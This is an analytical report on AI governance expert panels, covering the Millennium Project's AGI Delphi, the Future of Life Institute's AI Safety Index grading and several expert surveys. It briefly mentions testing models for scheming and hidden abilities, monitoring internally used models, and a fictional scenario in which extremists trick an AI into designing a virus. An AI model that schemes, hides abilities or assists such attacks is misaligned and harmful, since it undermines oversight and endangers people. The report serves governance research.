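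The organisers also chose the options. The appendix to the Phase 1 report lists seven possible models, with a verdict on each, from a paper that Jerome Glenn, the Millennium Project's chief executive, wrote for the European Commission. It rejects an agency like the one that inspects nuclear programmes as probably too static. The preferred model is a "TransInstitution", which could be the most effective but also the hardest to set up. In Phase 2, the multi-stakeholder body had the same label and came first. The raters may simply have agreed with Glenn, so this doesn't show that the organisers steered them. But it would have been better not to name SingularityNET as an example in the question on decentralised AGI, because an editor at its magazine was on the study team.

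Participants could also describe their own models. One suggested copying aviation, where each country licenses its own pilots and mechanics while the UN coordinates the rules. Another preferred the way governments regulate medicines, where a producer has to test its product and report the results, and can lose its licence if harm appears later. One person thought no global model could work until AGI was a mature technology with well-understood dangers. The staff printed these suggestions without ratings, so nobody knows how they would have scored against the five official models.

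### Who took part

In the Phase 2 report, the Millennium Project counts 229 people who gave at least one answer out of the 338 who signed in, but it also counts 113 who gave none, which would leave 225. This discrepancy is harmless, but later accounts introduced bigger ones. The Millennium Project's overview of the study gives a figure of 335 participants, which nobody explains. It is so close to the number who signed in that it probably includes about a hundred people who never rated anything.

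The country counts have a similar problem. The 65 countries are those of the 338 people who signed in, but Di Berardo (2026), in *Insights on AGI at the XVI HSE International Academic Conference*, pairs them with the smaller number of participants and reports 225 experts from 65 countries. The 47 countries in the publisher's description of the Millennium Project's 2025 book may be the figure for those who answered. It is therefore safer to cite 225 or 229 participants, and 179 to 190 for the five governance models.

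The Millennium Project recruited the panel through its open call, its Nodes and other contacts. Glenn's *Invitation to participate in AGI global governance* told participants that the report would list their names unless they objected, but would not connect anyone to an answer without their consent. The list includes many academics, consultants and futurists, a few retired officials, two science fiction authors and five people from LKS, a Spanish company. Nobody on it gives OpenAI, Google DeepMind or Anthropic as their employer. About 39% of the panel came from Europe, 22% from North America, 19% from Latin America, 17% from Asia and only 3% from Africa. Of those who stated their gender, 76% were men.

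The panels of the two phases also overlapped. Russell and at least three others among the 55 took part in the Delphi. So did Glenn, Theodore Gordon and two more of the nine people on the team that ran Phase 1. Their four votes could change a model's share by about two percentage points at most, so they can't have affected the results much. Still, organisers should probably not answer a questionnaire meant to collect other people's views.

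### From ratings to recommendations

The Phase 2 report opens with a list of recommendations for developers, governments, the UN and users. The staff included even the three proposals that scored lowest. Learning from weapons-treaty verification (28%) is first on the list for the UN, and continuous auditing through embedded software (29%) and a capacity for compassion (29%) are on the list for developers.

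In the panel's ratings, 70% gave a 9 or 10 to ensuring that if an AGI breaks its operating rules, people can turn it off and it also turns off automatically. This was one of the most popular items, but none of the recommendations directly includes it. The closest ones would make an AGI pause itself for evaluation after doing something unexpected, and stop it from operating its own power switch without an agreed procedure.

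The staff have a reasonable defence. A low share of 9s and 10s doesn't mean that the panel rejected an idea, and the staff seem to have made some changes in response to comments. One participant thought an AGI should be allowed to turn itself off unless it runs critical infrastructure, which may be why the recommendation on power switches allows for a procedure. The staff also added an exception to the ban on subliminal manipulation for people who consent, as in a weight-loss programme, after a commenter noted that some manipulation promotes healthy behaviour.

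But the staff didn't take up every good objection. About 60% of raters gave top marks to making AGI respect Isaac Asimov's three laws of robotics, the rules that robots in his fiction have to follow. A commenter pointed out that the laws are a plot device and that Asimov kept showing how they fail. The staff still put the laws into the recommendations unchanged. The list is therefore the staff's selection from what the panel discussed, not what the panel voted for.

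### Five scenarios to 2035

The Millennium Project (2024) announced in July 2024 that its five authors had written first drafts of their scenarios. They were Goertzel, Glenn, Mariana Todorova, José Cordeiro and David Wood. The last three chaired or co-chaired the organisation's Nodes in Bulgaria, Venezuela and the United Kingdom. The scenarios were mostly the work of insiders, since everyone except Goertzel had been on the Phase 1 team, and he was one of the 55 people whose views that team collected.

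According to Di Berardo's summary, the scenarios differ mainly in who ends up governing AGI. In "Humanity Gets Lucky", countries cooperate before it is too late. "UN AGI Governance" describes a formal system led by the UN, with several levels of authority. "ASI Awakens" (ASI is artificial superintelligence) describes a decentralised world. In "Robotto-san Becomes Prime Minister", institutions change gradually to accommodate AI rights, and in "Too Little, Too Late", they fail.

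Wood had already published a story of failed governance on his blog in June 2024. Its opening part has the same title as the project's failure scenario, so it is probably an early version of that scenario. In *Dateline* (Wood, 2024), an isolated AI narrator looks back from 1 January 2036, after humanity has died out, and recalls warnings that people failed to act on. Some are real, such as the WannaCry attack of 2017, which disrupted as many as 300,000 computers, and the two crashes of Boeing's 737 Max, in which pilots couldn't regain control from faulty software.

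The later warnings are fictional. In 2028, extremists who hate technology trick an AI model into helping them design a virus that kills nearly a billion people. Some members of the group try to alert the media, but editors find the story too unlikely and don't want to spread alarm. After the pandemic, researchers revive an unused second version of the EU's AI Act and try to make it law. National leaders ask safety experts for advice, dislike what they hear and return to advisers who flatter them, and the act never takes effect.

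Wood calls this scenario "self-unfulfilling" because he hopes it will help prevent what it describes. It also addresses a gap in the Delphi, whose panel rated how effective a UN agency would be, but not how likely governments are to create one or to keep supporting it after the first shock has passed. In Wood's story, the act is already written when the virus appears, but that makes no difference. A scenario can't show how likely such a failure is, but it can help treaty drafters see where a sensible proposal might stall.

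### The study of social coherence

In its next study, the Millennium Project asks how AGI could affect social coherence by 2035, and how people can make AGI more likely to strengthen coherence than weaken it. The organisers describe a coherent world as one where people share enough of a story to feel that they belong to the same humanity, without having to be alike. Di Berardo compares it to an opera, in which very different parts make one performance.

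The Millennium Project's staff chose the topic of *AGI Impacts on Social Coherence by 2035* because they had found little detailed research on it, apart from work on unemployment. They cite an earlier study on work and technology up to 2050 as a model. According to the paper, that study produced three scenarios, which groups in various countries discussed in 29 national workshops. The organisers condensed the suggestions into 90 actions, which a global panel then assessed.

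They plan to reverse part of the order used in the AGI governance study, where the panel rated the proposals before anyone wrote the scenarios. This time a Real-Time Delphi, open until 31 December 2026, will supply material for the scenarios. The Nodes will discuss these in national workshops and propose strategies, and further Delphi panels will rate how effective the strategies would be. This should give the raters more detail than a one-line proposal, but weak scenarios could affect every later step.

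Recruitment is slightly more selective than in 2023. The call is for futurists, AGI researchers, philosophers, social scientists such as anthropologists and psychologists, and others who work on AGI and its social effects, as well as people with "fresh insights" in these areas. Applicants have to describe their work to Glenn, but the call gives no criteria for accepting them. The panel will therefore consist largely of people who already think AGI's effects on society deserve attention. They may well come up with good material for scenarios, but their ratings won't show what AI researchers or social scientists in general believe.

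## How does the Future of Life Institute use expert panels?

The Future of Life Institute brings experts together at conferences, helps fund other organisations' studies (including the first phase of the Millennium Project's study) and asks outside reviewers to grade AI companies. It has no standing Delphi study on AGI.

The institute's 2017 conference at Asilomar in California produced a list of principles for AI. Participants discussed drafts and answered a survey, and the institute kept only the principles that passed a high threshold of agreement. This is a good way to find out what a group agrees on, but it favours broad wording. Suppose 95 out of 100 participants accept that developers should take safety seriously, and 60 accept that every developer should undergo an outside audit. Only the first statement would pass, though the second would be more useful to someone drafting a law.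 A Delphi report would normally keep the audit proposal, along with the arguments for and against it.

The institute's grading of companies is a larger and more regular exercise. It published the first AI Safety Index in December 2024 and has published three more editions since.

### From evidence to grades

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), the fourth edition, covers nine companies. The institute's staff began by choosing 37 indicators in six domains: risk assessment, current harms, safety frameworks (a company's published rules for handling dangerous capabilities), existential safety, governance and accountability, and information sharing. Some indicators are test results, such as a model's score on a Stanford safety benchmark. Others are about the company, such as how well it protects whistleblowers.

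The staff chose the companies by looking at a public leaderboard of AI models and at who was still investing in new ones. They also wanted at least one company each from North America, Europe and Asia. The French company Mistral is the only European one in the index, and it came last. The institute concludes from the failure of one American, one Chinese and one European company that inadequate safety is a global problem, but a single company is weak evidence about Europe.

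The staff then collected evidence up to 3 June 2026, mostly from the companies' own publications, news reports and other organisations' research. They also sent each company 35 questions, almost half about whistleblowing. The staff can't check most of what companies claim and have to assume official reports are truthful. Some important practices, such as how much a company spends on protecting its models from theft, are so rarely public that the index doesn't cover them.

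Seven reviewers received the evidence, arranged by domain and indicator. Each gave grades from A+ to F in the domains that matched their expertise, and could add a short justification. The institute's scale had fixed standards, so a company shouldn't get a good grade merely for being better than its rivals. But the institute did not weight the indicators within a domain, so one reviewer could base a grade for risk assessment mainly on outside testing, while another cared most about the company's own tests.

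Finally, the institute converted the letter grades into the points used in American universities, where an A+ is worth 4.3, an A 4.0, an A- 3.7, a B+ 3.3 and so on down to zero for an F. It averaged the reviewers' grades in each domain, then averaged the six domain scores. A company gets the highest letter grade whose point value its score meets or exceeds.

Suppose seven reviewers grade an invented company's safety framework B+, B, B-, C+, C, D and F. The domain score is

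(3.3 + 3.0 + 2.7 + 2.3 + 2.0 + 1.0 + 0) / 7 = 2.04,

which is a C. Seven reviewers who all gave a C would have produced the same letter, so a reader can't tell a unanimous panel from one that disagrees about nearly everything.

The result also depends on who grades the domain. Without the reviewer who gave the F, the score would be 14.3 / 6 = 2.38, a C+. Without the one who gave the B+, it would be 11.0 / 6 = 1.83, a C-. The effect on the overall score is a sixth as large, since there are six domains. Leaving out the reviewer who gave the F would raise the overall score by about 0.06, which can be enough to change the letter grade.

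OpenAI's overall grade shows how. It fell from C+ in December 2025 to C in July 2026, and the scorecard marks the change with a downward arrow. The score behind it fell from 2.31 to 2.28, just below the 2.3 needed for a C+. (The text of the 2026 report still calls it a C+ in one place.)

### Changes from one edition to the next

The four editions differ in who graded, which companies they graded and what they looked at.

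| Edition | Reviewers | Companies | Indicators | Highest overall grade |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| December 2024 | 7 | 6 | 42 | Anthropic, C |
| July 2025 | 6 | 7 | 33 | Anthropic, C+ |
| December 2025 | 8 | 8 | 35 | Anthropic, C+ |
| July 2026 | 7 | 9 | 37 | Anthropic, C+ |

The counts for the first edition come from the Future of Life Institute's *FLI AI Safety Index 2024* (2024), and Anthropic's grade comes from United Nations University's *AI Safety Alert*. Meta received a failing grade that year. For later editions, the institute published the scores behind the letter grades. These appear in its *AI Safety Index* (2025) for July 2025, its *AI Safety Index Winter 2025* (2025) for December, and its 2026 report.

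| Company | July 2025 | December 2025 | July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.64 | 2.67 | 2.66 |
| OpenAI | 2.10 | 2.31 | 2.28 |
| Google DeepMind | 1.76 | 2.08 | 2.01 |
| Meta | 1.06 | 1.10 | 1.32 |
| Z.ai (formerly Zhipu AI) | 0.62 | 1.12 | 0.88 |
| Alibaba Cloud | – | 0.98 | 0.87 |
| xAI | 1.23 | 1.17 | 0.65 |
| DeepSeek | 0.37 | 1.02 | 0.47 |
| Mistral | – | – | 0.33 |

The order of the top three is stable, and so is the large gap between them and the rest. Changes in the lower scores are harder to interpret. DeepSeek's score almost tripled in five months and then fell by more than half in the next seven. Its safety practices may have changed, but it seems unlikely that they changed that much in both directions.

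Sharon Li and Yi Zeng joined the panel for the December 2025 edition. Dylan Hadfield-Menell and Jessica Newman had left by July 2026, when Robert Trager joined. David Krueger, Tegan Maharaj, Sneha Revanur and Stuart Russell served on all four panels. The institute describes the panel as largely unchanged, which is fair, but the worked example shows that one reviewer can be enough to change a grade. If the institute separately published the continuing reviewers' average grades in the domains they graded each time, readers could see how much of a change in grades came from new reviewers.

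The indicators also changed. Lobbying on AI safety rules counted towards governance in July 2025 but towards information sharing by December, and information sharing grew from six indicators to ten. The institute also replaced two tests of how well models resist attack with a set of benchmarks from the Center for AI Safety. A company's grade in these domains could therefore have changed even if the company had done nothing new.

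Free weighting also makes the indicator list an imperfect guide to what the reviewers are grading, as the grades for current harms illustrate. OpenAI fell from a B in July 2025 to a C- in December. The institute's press release, *AI Company Safety Practices Fall Short of Public Commitments* (Cumming, 2025), attributes lower scores in this domain largely to "horrific incidents involving ChatGPT". But none of the domain's seven indicators in that edition was about incidents. The reviewers had evidently, and reasonably, taken them into account anyway. In 2026 the institute added one indicator for major safety incidents and another for military use. OpenAI's grade then rose to a C, although the reviewers again mentioned lawsuits over self-harm and deaths.

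Even fixed standards can become stricter in practice. A reviewer may reasonably expect more careful testing of a system that can find unknown software flaws by itself than of one that can't. Anthropic's nearly constant score could mean that its practices stayed the same, or that they improved about as fast as the reviewers' expectations rose.

### The grades for existential safety

The existential safety domain covers how companies prepare for extreme risks from future systems that could match or exceed human capabilities. Its four indicators are a company's strategy, its monitoring and control of the models it uses internally, its technical safety research and its support for outside researchers.

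Anthropic received a D in both 2025 editions and a D+ in 2026. OpenAI rose from an F to a D and then to a D+, while Google DeepMind rose from a D- to a D and stayed there. Every other company received an F in each of these three editions that included it. According to the 2026 report's summary, no company exceeds a C-, which is true, but the highest grade was a D+.

Despite OpenAI's rise, the reviewers found that none of the three leaders had an explicit safety strategy, according to the Future of Life Institute. The three scored better than the others only because of their research and their support for outside researchers. The reviewers also criticised the four largest American developers they graded other than xAI for weakening earlier pledges to pause development if their systems became too dangerous.

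Some of the low grades reflect contested views about what counts as adequate. One reviewer objected to relying mainly on interpretability, the study of a model's internal workings, arguing that detecting a problem doesn't prevent it and that looking inside a model leaves out how people use it. A researcher who sees interpretability as a promising first step could give the same work a higher grade. Russell has asked companies to prove that the annual risk of losing control is below one in a hundred million, as with nuclear reactors. No company is close to proving this, so a reviewer who applied that standard strictly would fail all of them, while one who gave credit for serious research would not.

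The institute says that leading governance frameworks don't explicitly cover existential risk strategy, and that it included the domain because planning for such risks is urgent. If only the other five domains counted, Anthropic's overall score would be about 2.9, a B-, and the claim that no company did better than a C+ would no longer hold. That isn't a reason to drop the domain, since someone who thinks AGI could end human life might want it to count for much more than a sixth. But the overall grade depends partly on a judgement about which risks matter, and readers who disagree with that judgement can use the domain grades instead.

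### What happens when a company doesn't reply

In 2026, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Z.ai answered the questionnaire. They also took the first five places, although Z.ai beat Alibaba Cloud by only 0.01.

There are at least three possible reasons for this pattern. Companies with better practices have more to gain from describing them. Companies that answer the questionnaire also give reviewers evidence that isn't public, including some of what the panel knew about whistleblowing policies. And answering it is one of the ten indicators for information sharing, so not answering counts directly against a company.

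For Meta and xAI, the effect of answering the questionnaire can't be separated from other factors. Meta had not answered in December 2025 but did in 2026, and its score rose by 0.22. It had also published a more detailed safety framework. xAI answered in December 2025 but not in 2026, and its score fell by 0.52, but reviewers had also seen reports that its Grok model had generated sexual images of children.

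Reviewers also differed over how to treat missing evidence. On governance, some found little to evaluate at DeepSeek, Z.ai and Mistral, while others noted that there were no reports of those companies retaliating against whistleblowers. A low grade for such a company may mean either that it behaves badly or that outsiders don't know how it behaves.

How much information is public also depends on where a company is based. Chinese companies make fewer voluntary commitments, partly because they deal with regulators in other ways. The institute therefore gives its reviewers a summary of Chinese rules and lets them decide how much credit a company deserves for operating under them. This is better than judging every company by American habits, but it adds another judgement on which reviewers may differ.

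Disclosure can also expose a company to criticism. OpenAI was the only company to disclose how its outside testing related to its internal use of a model, and the testing finished only after a period of broad internal use. The institute's recommendations for OpenAI include evaluating the risks of internal use earlier. A company that kept quiet would have avoided that criticism, but OpenAI still came first in risk assessment, so openness doesn't seem to have hurt it much.

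### How far do the reviewers agree?

Outsiders can't calculate how widely the reviewers' grades differ, because the Future of Life Institute keeps individual grades confidential so that reviewers can be candid, and it publishes no measure of the spread. The quoted comments show some disagreement. On risk assessment, two reviewers singled out OpenAI for the breadth of its work, while another praised Anthropic's tests for scheming and AI research ability. But the institute's staff choose which comments to quote, so the comments give only a rough idea of how much the reviewers disagree.

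The institute could publish the highest and lowest grade in each domain without naming anyone. It could also ask for separate grades within a domain. *A Grading Rubric for AI Safety Frameworks* proposes a grade for each of seven criteria, which 21 indicators make concrete. Readers could then see whether a company's framework lost marks for vague thresholds or weak oversight. But a fixed list may miss something an experienced reviewer would notice, as the incidents involving ChatGPT show.

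### Can a campaigning organisation run a neutral review?

The institute is open about its aims. Its two-page summary says the index is meant to create "reputational pressure to meet higher standards" (Future of Life Institute, July 2026). In February 2026 the institute also launched a multimillion-dollar campaign for AI regulation. When the July 2025 grades came out, its president, Max Tegmark, said they showed that self-regulation wasn't working and that binding safety standards were the only solution. The grades may support his claim about self-regulation, but they can't establish that binding standards are the only solution, because the panel didn't compare them with anything else.

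One indicator in the index is whether a company has endorsed the October 2025 statement calling for a ban on superintelligence until there is broad scientific agreement that it can be controlled. The statement was part of the institute's own campaigning, and Kulp (2025), in *It’s ‘kind of jarring’*, reports that the institute enlisted public figures to sign it. Another indicator is whether the company answered the institute's questionnaire, so two of the ten indicators for information sharing reward cooperation with the institute. If a reviewer weighted all ten equally, those two would make up a thirtieth of the overall score. That is too little to explain the gap between Anthropic and Mistral, but the endorsement indicator still doesn't belong under information sharing, because a company can be open about its products and oppose a ban.

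The choice of reviewers probably matters more. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* notes that several panel members are prominent researchers and advocates who share serious concerns about advanced AI. Revanur leads a group that campaigns for AI regulation, and Krueger initiated a well-known public statement on AI risk. Russell and Tegmark were also among the 55 people in the Millennium Project's first phase, and Russell took part in its Delphi. When these panels agree that companies lack a plan for AGI, the agreement comes partly from the same people.

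The institute has a reasonable defence. It names its reviewers, says it chose them for their expertise and lack of conflicts of interest, and publishes the evidence they saw. To avoid such conflicts, it preferred academics to people in industry for the first panel. It also took its safety framework indicators from another organisation, SaferAI, and acknowledges that reviewers' backgrounds shape their judgements. The factual part of the index is easier to check than most expert judgements about AGI, because anyone can look up whether a company has published a whistleblowing policy or allowed outside testing.

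Even with open evidence, the panel must decide how harshly to grade it. A panel less worried about extinction might well rank the companies in much the same order but give them higher grades, so the ranking is probably more reliable than the letter grades. Neither certifies that a particular model is safe to use, as eWeek's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* (2026) points out.

Mistral has objected to the method. It told Axios that the index penalises companies that publish their models' weights (the numbers that make a model work) so that customers can run and adapt the models themselves. Mistral argues that customers can add the safety controls they need, and that letting a few companies decide in private what is safe is also a risk. The objection has some merit, because one indicator is about stopping users from removing safeguards through further training, and this is much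 harder to stop once the weights are public. But Mistral also had no published safety framework or whistleblowing policy, and it could have written both without changing how it releases its models.

Tegmark told Axios that the questionnaire was already influencing discussions inside companies. Whistleblowing policies are the best place to look for such an effect. In July 2025, OpenAI was the only company in the index with a published policy, and the institute recommended that Anthropic publish one. By December, Anthropic had promised to do so, and by July 2026 it had. New state laws and press coverage were also putting pressure on companies, so the index may not have been the cause. Still, the recommendation was specific enough for outsiders to check whether Anthropic had followed it.

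## Which governance measures do other expert panels put first?

Other expert panels usually rate three governance measures for advanced AI near the top: testing a system for dangers before its release, having outsiders audit it, and reporting accidents. The experts are less keen on giving governments or an international body the power to hold a system back. But most of these panels let people approve of every measure at once, as the Millennium Project did with its 41 requirements, so a high rating doesn't show what anyone would give up to get a measure adopted.

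### Tests, audits and incident reports

In spring 2023, a team at the Centre for the Governance of AI, a research organisation, surveyed experts on what companies trying to build AGI should do. *Towards best practices in AGI safety and governance* (Schuett, Dreksler and colleagues, 2023) reports that 51 of the 92 invited experts from these companies, universities and civil society replied. They rated up to 50 statements from -2 (strongly disagree) to 2 (strongly agree).

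| Most agreement | Mean | Least agreement | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assess risks before release | 1.9 | Tell other AI companies before release | 0.4 |
| Test for dangerous capabilities | 1.9 | Don't release models far more capable than any existing one | 0.6 |
| Commission outside audits before release | 1.8 | Let researchers from rival companies examine models before release | 0.7 |
| Restrict who can use powerful models, and how | 1.8 | Notify people whom a model will harm | 0.9 |
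| Hire outside "red teams" to look for weaknesses | 1.8 | Notify a government body before release | 0.9 |

Even the least popular statement has a positive average, and respondents disagreed in only 4.5% of the 2,285 ratings. Half the respondents finished within 11 minutes, or roughly 15 seconds per rating.

The companies were already doing much of what the experts liked best. According to Schuett and colleagues, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic were all using red teams and working on tests for dangerous capabilities, and OpenAI had said it would commission outside audits. Experts can agree more easily that companies should do something when the companies have already committed to it. This can't fully explain the agreement, though, because the experts also supported a board risk committee (1.4) and an internal audit team (1.3), which none of the companies seemed to have.

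In a later survey, *Effective Mitigations for Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI*, Uuk, Brouwer and colleagues (2024) asked 76 experts whether each of 27 measures would effectively reduce four kinds of risk: disruption of critical sectors, harm to democracy, discrimination, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear dangers. Each range in the table runs from the lowest agreement across the four risks to the highest.

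| Measure | Schuett and colleagues: should companies do it? (-2 to 2) | Uuk and colleagues: would it reduce the risk? (% agreeing) |
|---|---|---|
| Risk assessment before release | 1.9 | 70–86 |
| Outside audit before release | 1.8 | 62–87 |
| Incident reporting | 1.7 | 70–91 |
| Halt when a system proves too dangerous | 1.6 | 51–78 |

The two surveys aren't fully independent. Risto Uuk and colleagues took some of their measures, including risk assessments and audits, partly from the 2023 study, and Noemi Dreksler worked on both. Uuk and two of his co-authors were at the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for AI regulation. The second survey therefore confirms the first less strongly than one by a separate team with its own list of measures would, though this doesn't make the answers wrong.

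Experts can rank a measure first only if the survey lists it. Schuett and colleagues had no statement about protecting whistleblowers, and a respondent suggested it as a missing practice. Uuk and colleagues included it, and it became one of their eight priority measures, with 66 to 75% of experts agreeing that it would reduce each risk.

### Agreement is cheap when nobody has to choose

The statement on audits in the 2023 survey is only that companies should commission them before deploying powerful models. It leaves open who pays, how much access the auditors get and whether a bad result stops the release. Schuett and colleagues suspect that the abstract wording raised agreement, but they consider it useful because others can work out the details of practices that have broad support. That is reasonable, though most of the costs depend on those details.

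Uuk and colleagues' results rest on the assumption that the law would require each measure, companies would carry it out well and competent regulators would oversee them. This assumption isolates whether a measure can work, but leaves out much of what makes regulation difficult.

Suppose ten experts rate three measures for a small AI company: an outside audit, in-house testing and incident reporting. All ten give all three top marks, so the ratings don't show which measure the panel puts first. When asked to pick one, six experts choose the audit, three choose testing and one chooses incident reporting.

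Suppose the company has $1 million to spend, and the audit costs $800,000, the testing $500,000 and the reporting $200,000. It can't afford both the audit and the testing, but it can combine the reporting with either. Reporting therefore belongs in any sensible package, even though nine of the ten experts would have put something else first. The ratings, the ranking and the budget each give a different result, although the experts' opinions are the same in all three.

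Some of the real panels made people choose between measures. Uuk and colleagues asked their experts for a preferred combination of up to ten measures from a list of 27. Incident reporting, outside audits and risk assessments before release each appeared in more than 40% of the combinations. The 40% threshold is not very demanding, because each measure would appear in about 37% of combinations if everyone picked ten at random.

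A more recent Delphi used both formats, but for risks rather than measures. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) surveyed 272 experts over three rounds in late 2025. The experts rated the severity of 24 risks from 1 to 5, and the five highest averages were nearly tied, at 3.44 to 3.49. Each expert also listed the three risks that concerned them most. AI-enabled weapons and cyberattacks came first, appearing on 26.8% of the lists, compared with the 12.5% expected from random picks.

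The order of the risks also changed. Competition between developers tied for first place on severity but wasn't among the five most frequent choices. Overreliance on AI ranked 20th on severity but eighth among the choices. The format may not be the only reason, since people rated severity only for risks in their own field but could choose from all 24.

Experts in the same Delphi agreed on who should act. On a scale where 5 meant "primarily responsible", the developers of general-purpose AI received a median of 4 or 5 for nearly every risk, and so did governments, regulators and standards bodies. The experts didn't have to divide a fixed amount of responsibility between these groups, so the ratings don't show whether companies or regulators should act first.

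MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*, a web page about the study, presents enforced rules and international coordination as implications the experts point to. Some experts called for regulation in their comments, but the panel didn't rate any particular rule. The case for enforcement is mainly the researchers' own. They argue that a developer that slows down for safety bears all the cost but shares the benefit with everyone.

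### What a budget does to a list

Technical researchers have also set priorities, though for research rather than regulation. O'Brien, Dolan and colleagues (2025), in *Expert Survey*, invited 515 researchers to assess 105 areas of AI reliability and security, and 53 replied. Respondents rated an area's importance from 1 to 5 by how far they agreed that solving its main problems would significantly reduce the risk of severe harm, meaning more than 100 deaths or $10 billion in economic impact. They used the same scale for tractability, based on whether an extra $10 million over two years would bring significant, measurable progress. O'Brien and colleagues then multiplied the average importance and tractability ratings.

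The winner was research on forecasting which new abilities will emerge as models grow. Its importance averaged 5.00 and its tractability 4.25, so its score was

5.00 × 4.25 = 21.25,

out of a possible 25. But only three people had rated its importance and four its tractability. If one of the three had answered 4 instead of 5, the importance average would have been 4.67 and the score 19.83, which would have put the area third. With a 3 from that person, it would have been sixth.

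The exact order is therefore uncertain, but the general pattern is probably more reliable. Six of the top ten areas concern better tests for dangerous capabilities. One of these, which 16 people rated, is about uncovering abilities that a model hides or that nobody has measured. This matters for the governance panels' favourite measure, because a law requiring companies to test for dangerous capabilities achieves little if nobody knows how to do the tests well, and these researchers evidently think there is a lot left to learn.

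The budget strongly affected how some areas scored. Controlling who can access a model and hardening the interfaces they use scored 4.75 for importance, as high as testing for deception and scheming. But it scored only 2.75 for tractability, which gave it an overall score of 13.06, while testing for deception scored 20.19 and came third. O'Brien and colleagues think access control needs a larger programme over several years, so a panel considering a budget of a billion dollars might have ranked it much higher.

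Even here, the researchers didn't have to choose between areas, because they judged each one as if it would get its own $10 million. Funding all 105 would cost just over $1 billion. Asking each researcher to divide, say, $100 million among the areas would have forced them to turn some down. 52 of the 53 researchers rated at least one area 4 or higher on both scales.

### What experts want and what they expect

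Even a measure that is popular, effective and affordable may never be adopted. In *Governing rapid technological change*, Ojanen, Anttila and colleagues (2025) tried to separate these questions in a policy Delphi on European AI governance. They invited 203 experts in 2024, of whom 22 answered the first round and 19 the second. Twelve people answered both, so 29 took part overall. The organisers didn't give participants the full first-round results and ask them to revise their answers, so the study was closer to two linked surveys than to a classical Delphi.

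In the first round, the experts rated how desirable and how probable various developments were, both from 1 to 5.

| Development | Desirability (mean) | Probability (mean) |
|---|---|---|
| Robust global AI governance, through treaties or international bodies, by 2030 | 4.38 | 2.91 |
| New ways for citizens to take part in EU AI governance, such as citizen panels | 4.14 | 2.82 |
| Public digital infrastructure and open-source systems at the core of Europe's success in AI | 3.95 | 3.09 |
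| A powerful European AI Office within five years | 3.91 | 3.23 |
| The AI Act's risk-based approach stays suitable as AI advances | 3.70 | 3.10 |
| Severe restrictions on ever larger models in the next few years, for safety reasons | 3.33 | 2.68 |

The experts seem to have expected less of all six developments than they wanted, with the widest gaps for global governance and citizen participation. Ojanen and colleagues conclude that the experts saw the most desirable policies as the least probable. That fits the size of the gaps, but the least probable development, severe restrictions on large models, was also the least desirable of the six.

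Ojanen and colleagues also describe the desirable policies as less feasible, but this is mostly their interpretation, since the scale measured probability. A feasible policy can still be unlikely. For example, the EU could probably set up a citizen panel fairly easily, but may not do so if no politician wants one. A reliable test for deception might have every politician's support and still be beyond what researchers can do. In Uuk and colleagues' survey, at least 91% of the experts considered each measure technically feasible, but someone could share that view and still expect governments to adopt few of the measures.

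The European study also shows that forced ranking can mislead. When the experts ranked five priorities, the result was close to a tie. Transparent and trustworthy systems came first with an average rank of 2.81, and citizen participation came last with 3.14, while random ranking would have given each about 3. Ojanen and colleagues still take the last place of citizen participation as a sign that people prefer technical rules when they have to choose. But when respondents picked the three most important gaps in the EU's approach, 45% included the lack of ways for citizens to participate. Two other gaps also reached 45%, and only the concentration of power in large American companies was picked more often, at 55%. Some respondents complained that the ranking questions were hard because they considered many options equally important, and the organisers dropped those questions in the second round.

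The second round, which asked what would keep the AI Act useful as technology changes, had a clearer result. Enough resources for enforcement ranked first, with 84% of the experts rating this as important. Regulatory "sandboxes", where companies try out products under supervision before they have to comply fully, came last. Providing enough resources for enforcement may be the most practical advice from any of these panels, because it applies to almost any rule on the other lists.

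### Licensing, a global agency and pauses

Support is weaker for measures that would give an outside authority more power over companies. Schuett and colleagues didn't include licensing among their 50 statements. The closest statement was that companies should register large training runs with a government body. It averaged 1.1, the lowest score among the statements about development. They speculate that respondents weren't sure which body would be suitable. In the European Delphi, 58% agreed that the EU should regulate the chips and computing power behind AI and 21% disagreed, which fell short of a consensus.

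The disagreement over global governance is partly about the United Nations. About 86% of the European experts thought robust global governance by 2030 was desirable. But they rated broad cooperation through the UN lowest of five forums for cooperation, with an average of 2.79, compared with 3.63 for work on technical standards and 3.58 for international agreements. Just under half the raters on the Millennium Project's panel supported a UN agency.

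The UN AI Advisory Body's *Governing AI for Humanity* (2024) makes more modest recommendations, including a scientific panel, a policy dialogue twice a year and a small AI office in the UN Secretariat. The UN's contents list for the report places the question of an international AI agency in a separate section of reflections on institutional models. The body's members also commissioned an expert survey, the AI Risk Global Pulse Check, which the UN describes as the most comprehensive exercise of its kind. The survey covered AI risks, so it shouldn't be read as expert support for any of the institutions in the report.

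Experts' support for a pause depends heavily on how the question is worded. Those in the 2023 survey gave an average rating of 1.6 to pausing development if "sufficiently dangerous capabilities are detected". Almost anyone can accept that, because the word "sufficiently" lets each person imagine their own threshold. Uuk and colleagues asked about a more specific version, in which a third party sets red lines and crossing one triggers an immediate halt. Between 51% and 78% agreed that this would reduce risk, with the share depending on the kind of risk. Among the European experts, 48% found severe restrictions on larger models desirable, 29% were neutral and 24% found them undesirable. None of these results shows how many experts would support stopping a particular company's training run.

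### Who is missing from the panels

Two of the panels included few people from industry. About six of Uuk and colleagues' experts (7.9%) came from industry, compared with 40.8% from universities and 39.5% from non-profits. Only three of the 29 European experts came from industry, and only one of them answered the second round, in which 80% rejected continued reliance on industry self-regulation. Ojanen and colleagues acknowledge that this mix may have increased the panel's faith in formal regulation. People who have to comply with a rule may exaggerate its cost, but they are also more likely to notice that it duplicates an existing rule or that no auditor is available.

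The 2023 survey had the opposite balance, with 25 respondents from AI companies and 13 each from universities and civil society. The company staff were more supportive on average (1.54) than the academics (1.16) or civil society respondents (1.36), which seems surprising, since their employers would bear the costs. But Schuett and colleagues chose people for their knowledge of AGI safety and governance, so the company staff's views may differ from those of the colleagues who decide when a product goes on sale. Of the 12 company staff who agreed to be named, 11 worked at Google DeepMind and one at Anthropic.

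The company staff also gave lower scores to some of the measures that would restrict them most. They rated pausing when dangers appear at 1.4, compared with 1.9 from everyone else, and notifying a government before release at 0.5, compared with 1.5 from the academics. With groups this small, neither difference was statistically significant. Still, a panel of only those academics would have ranked government notification in the middle of the list instead of near the bottom.

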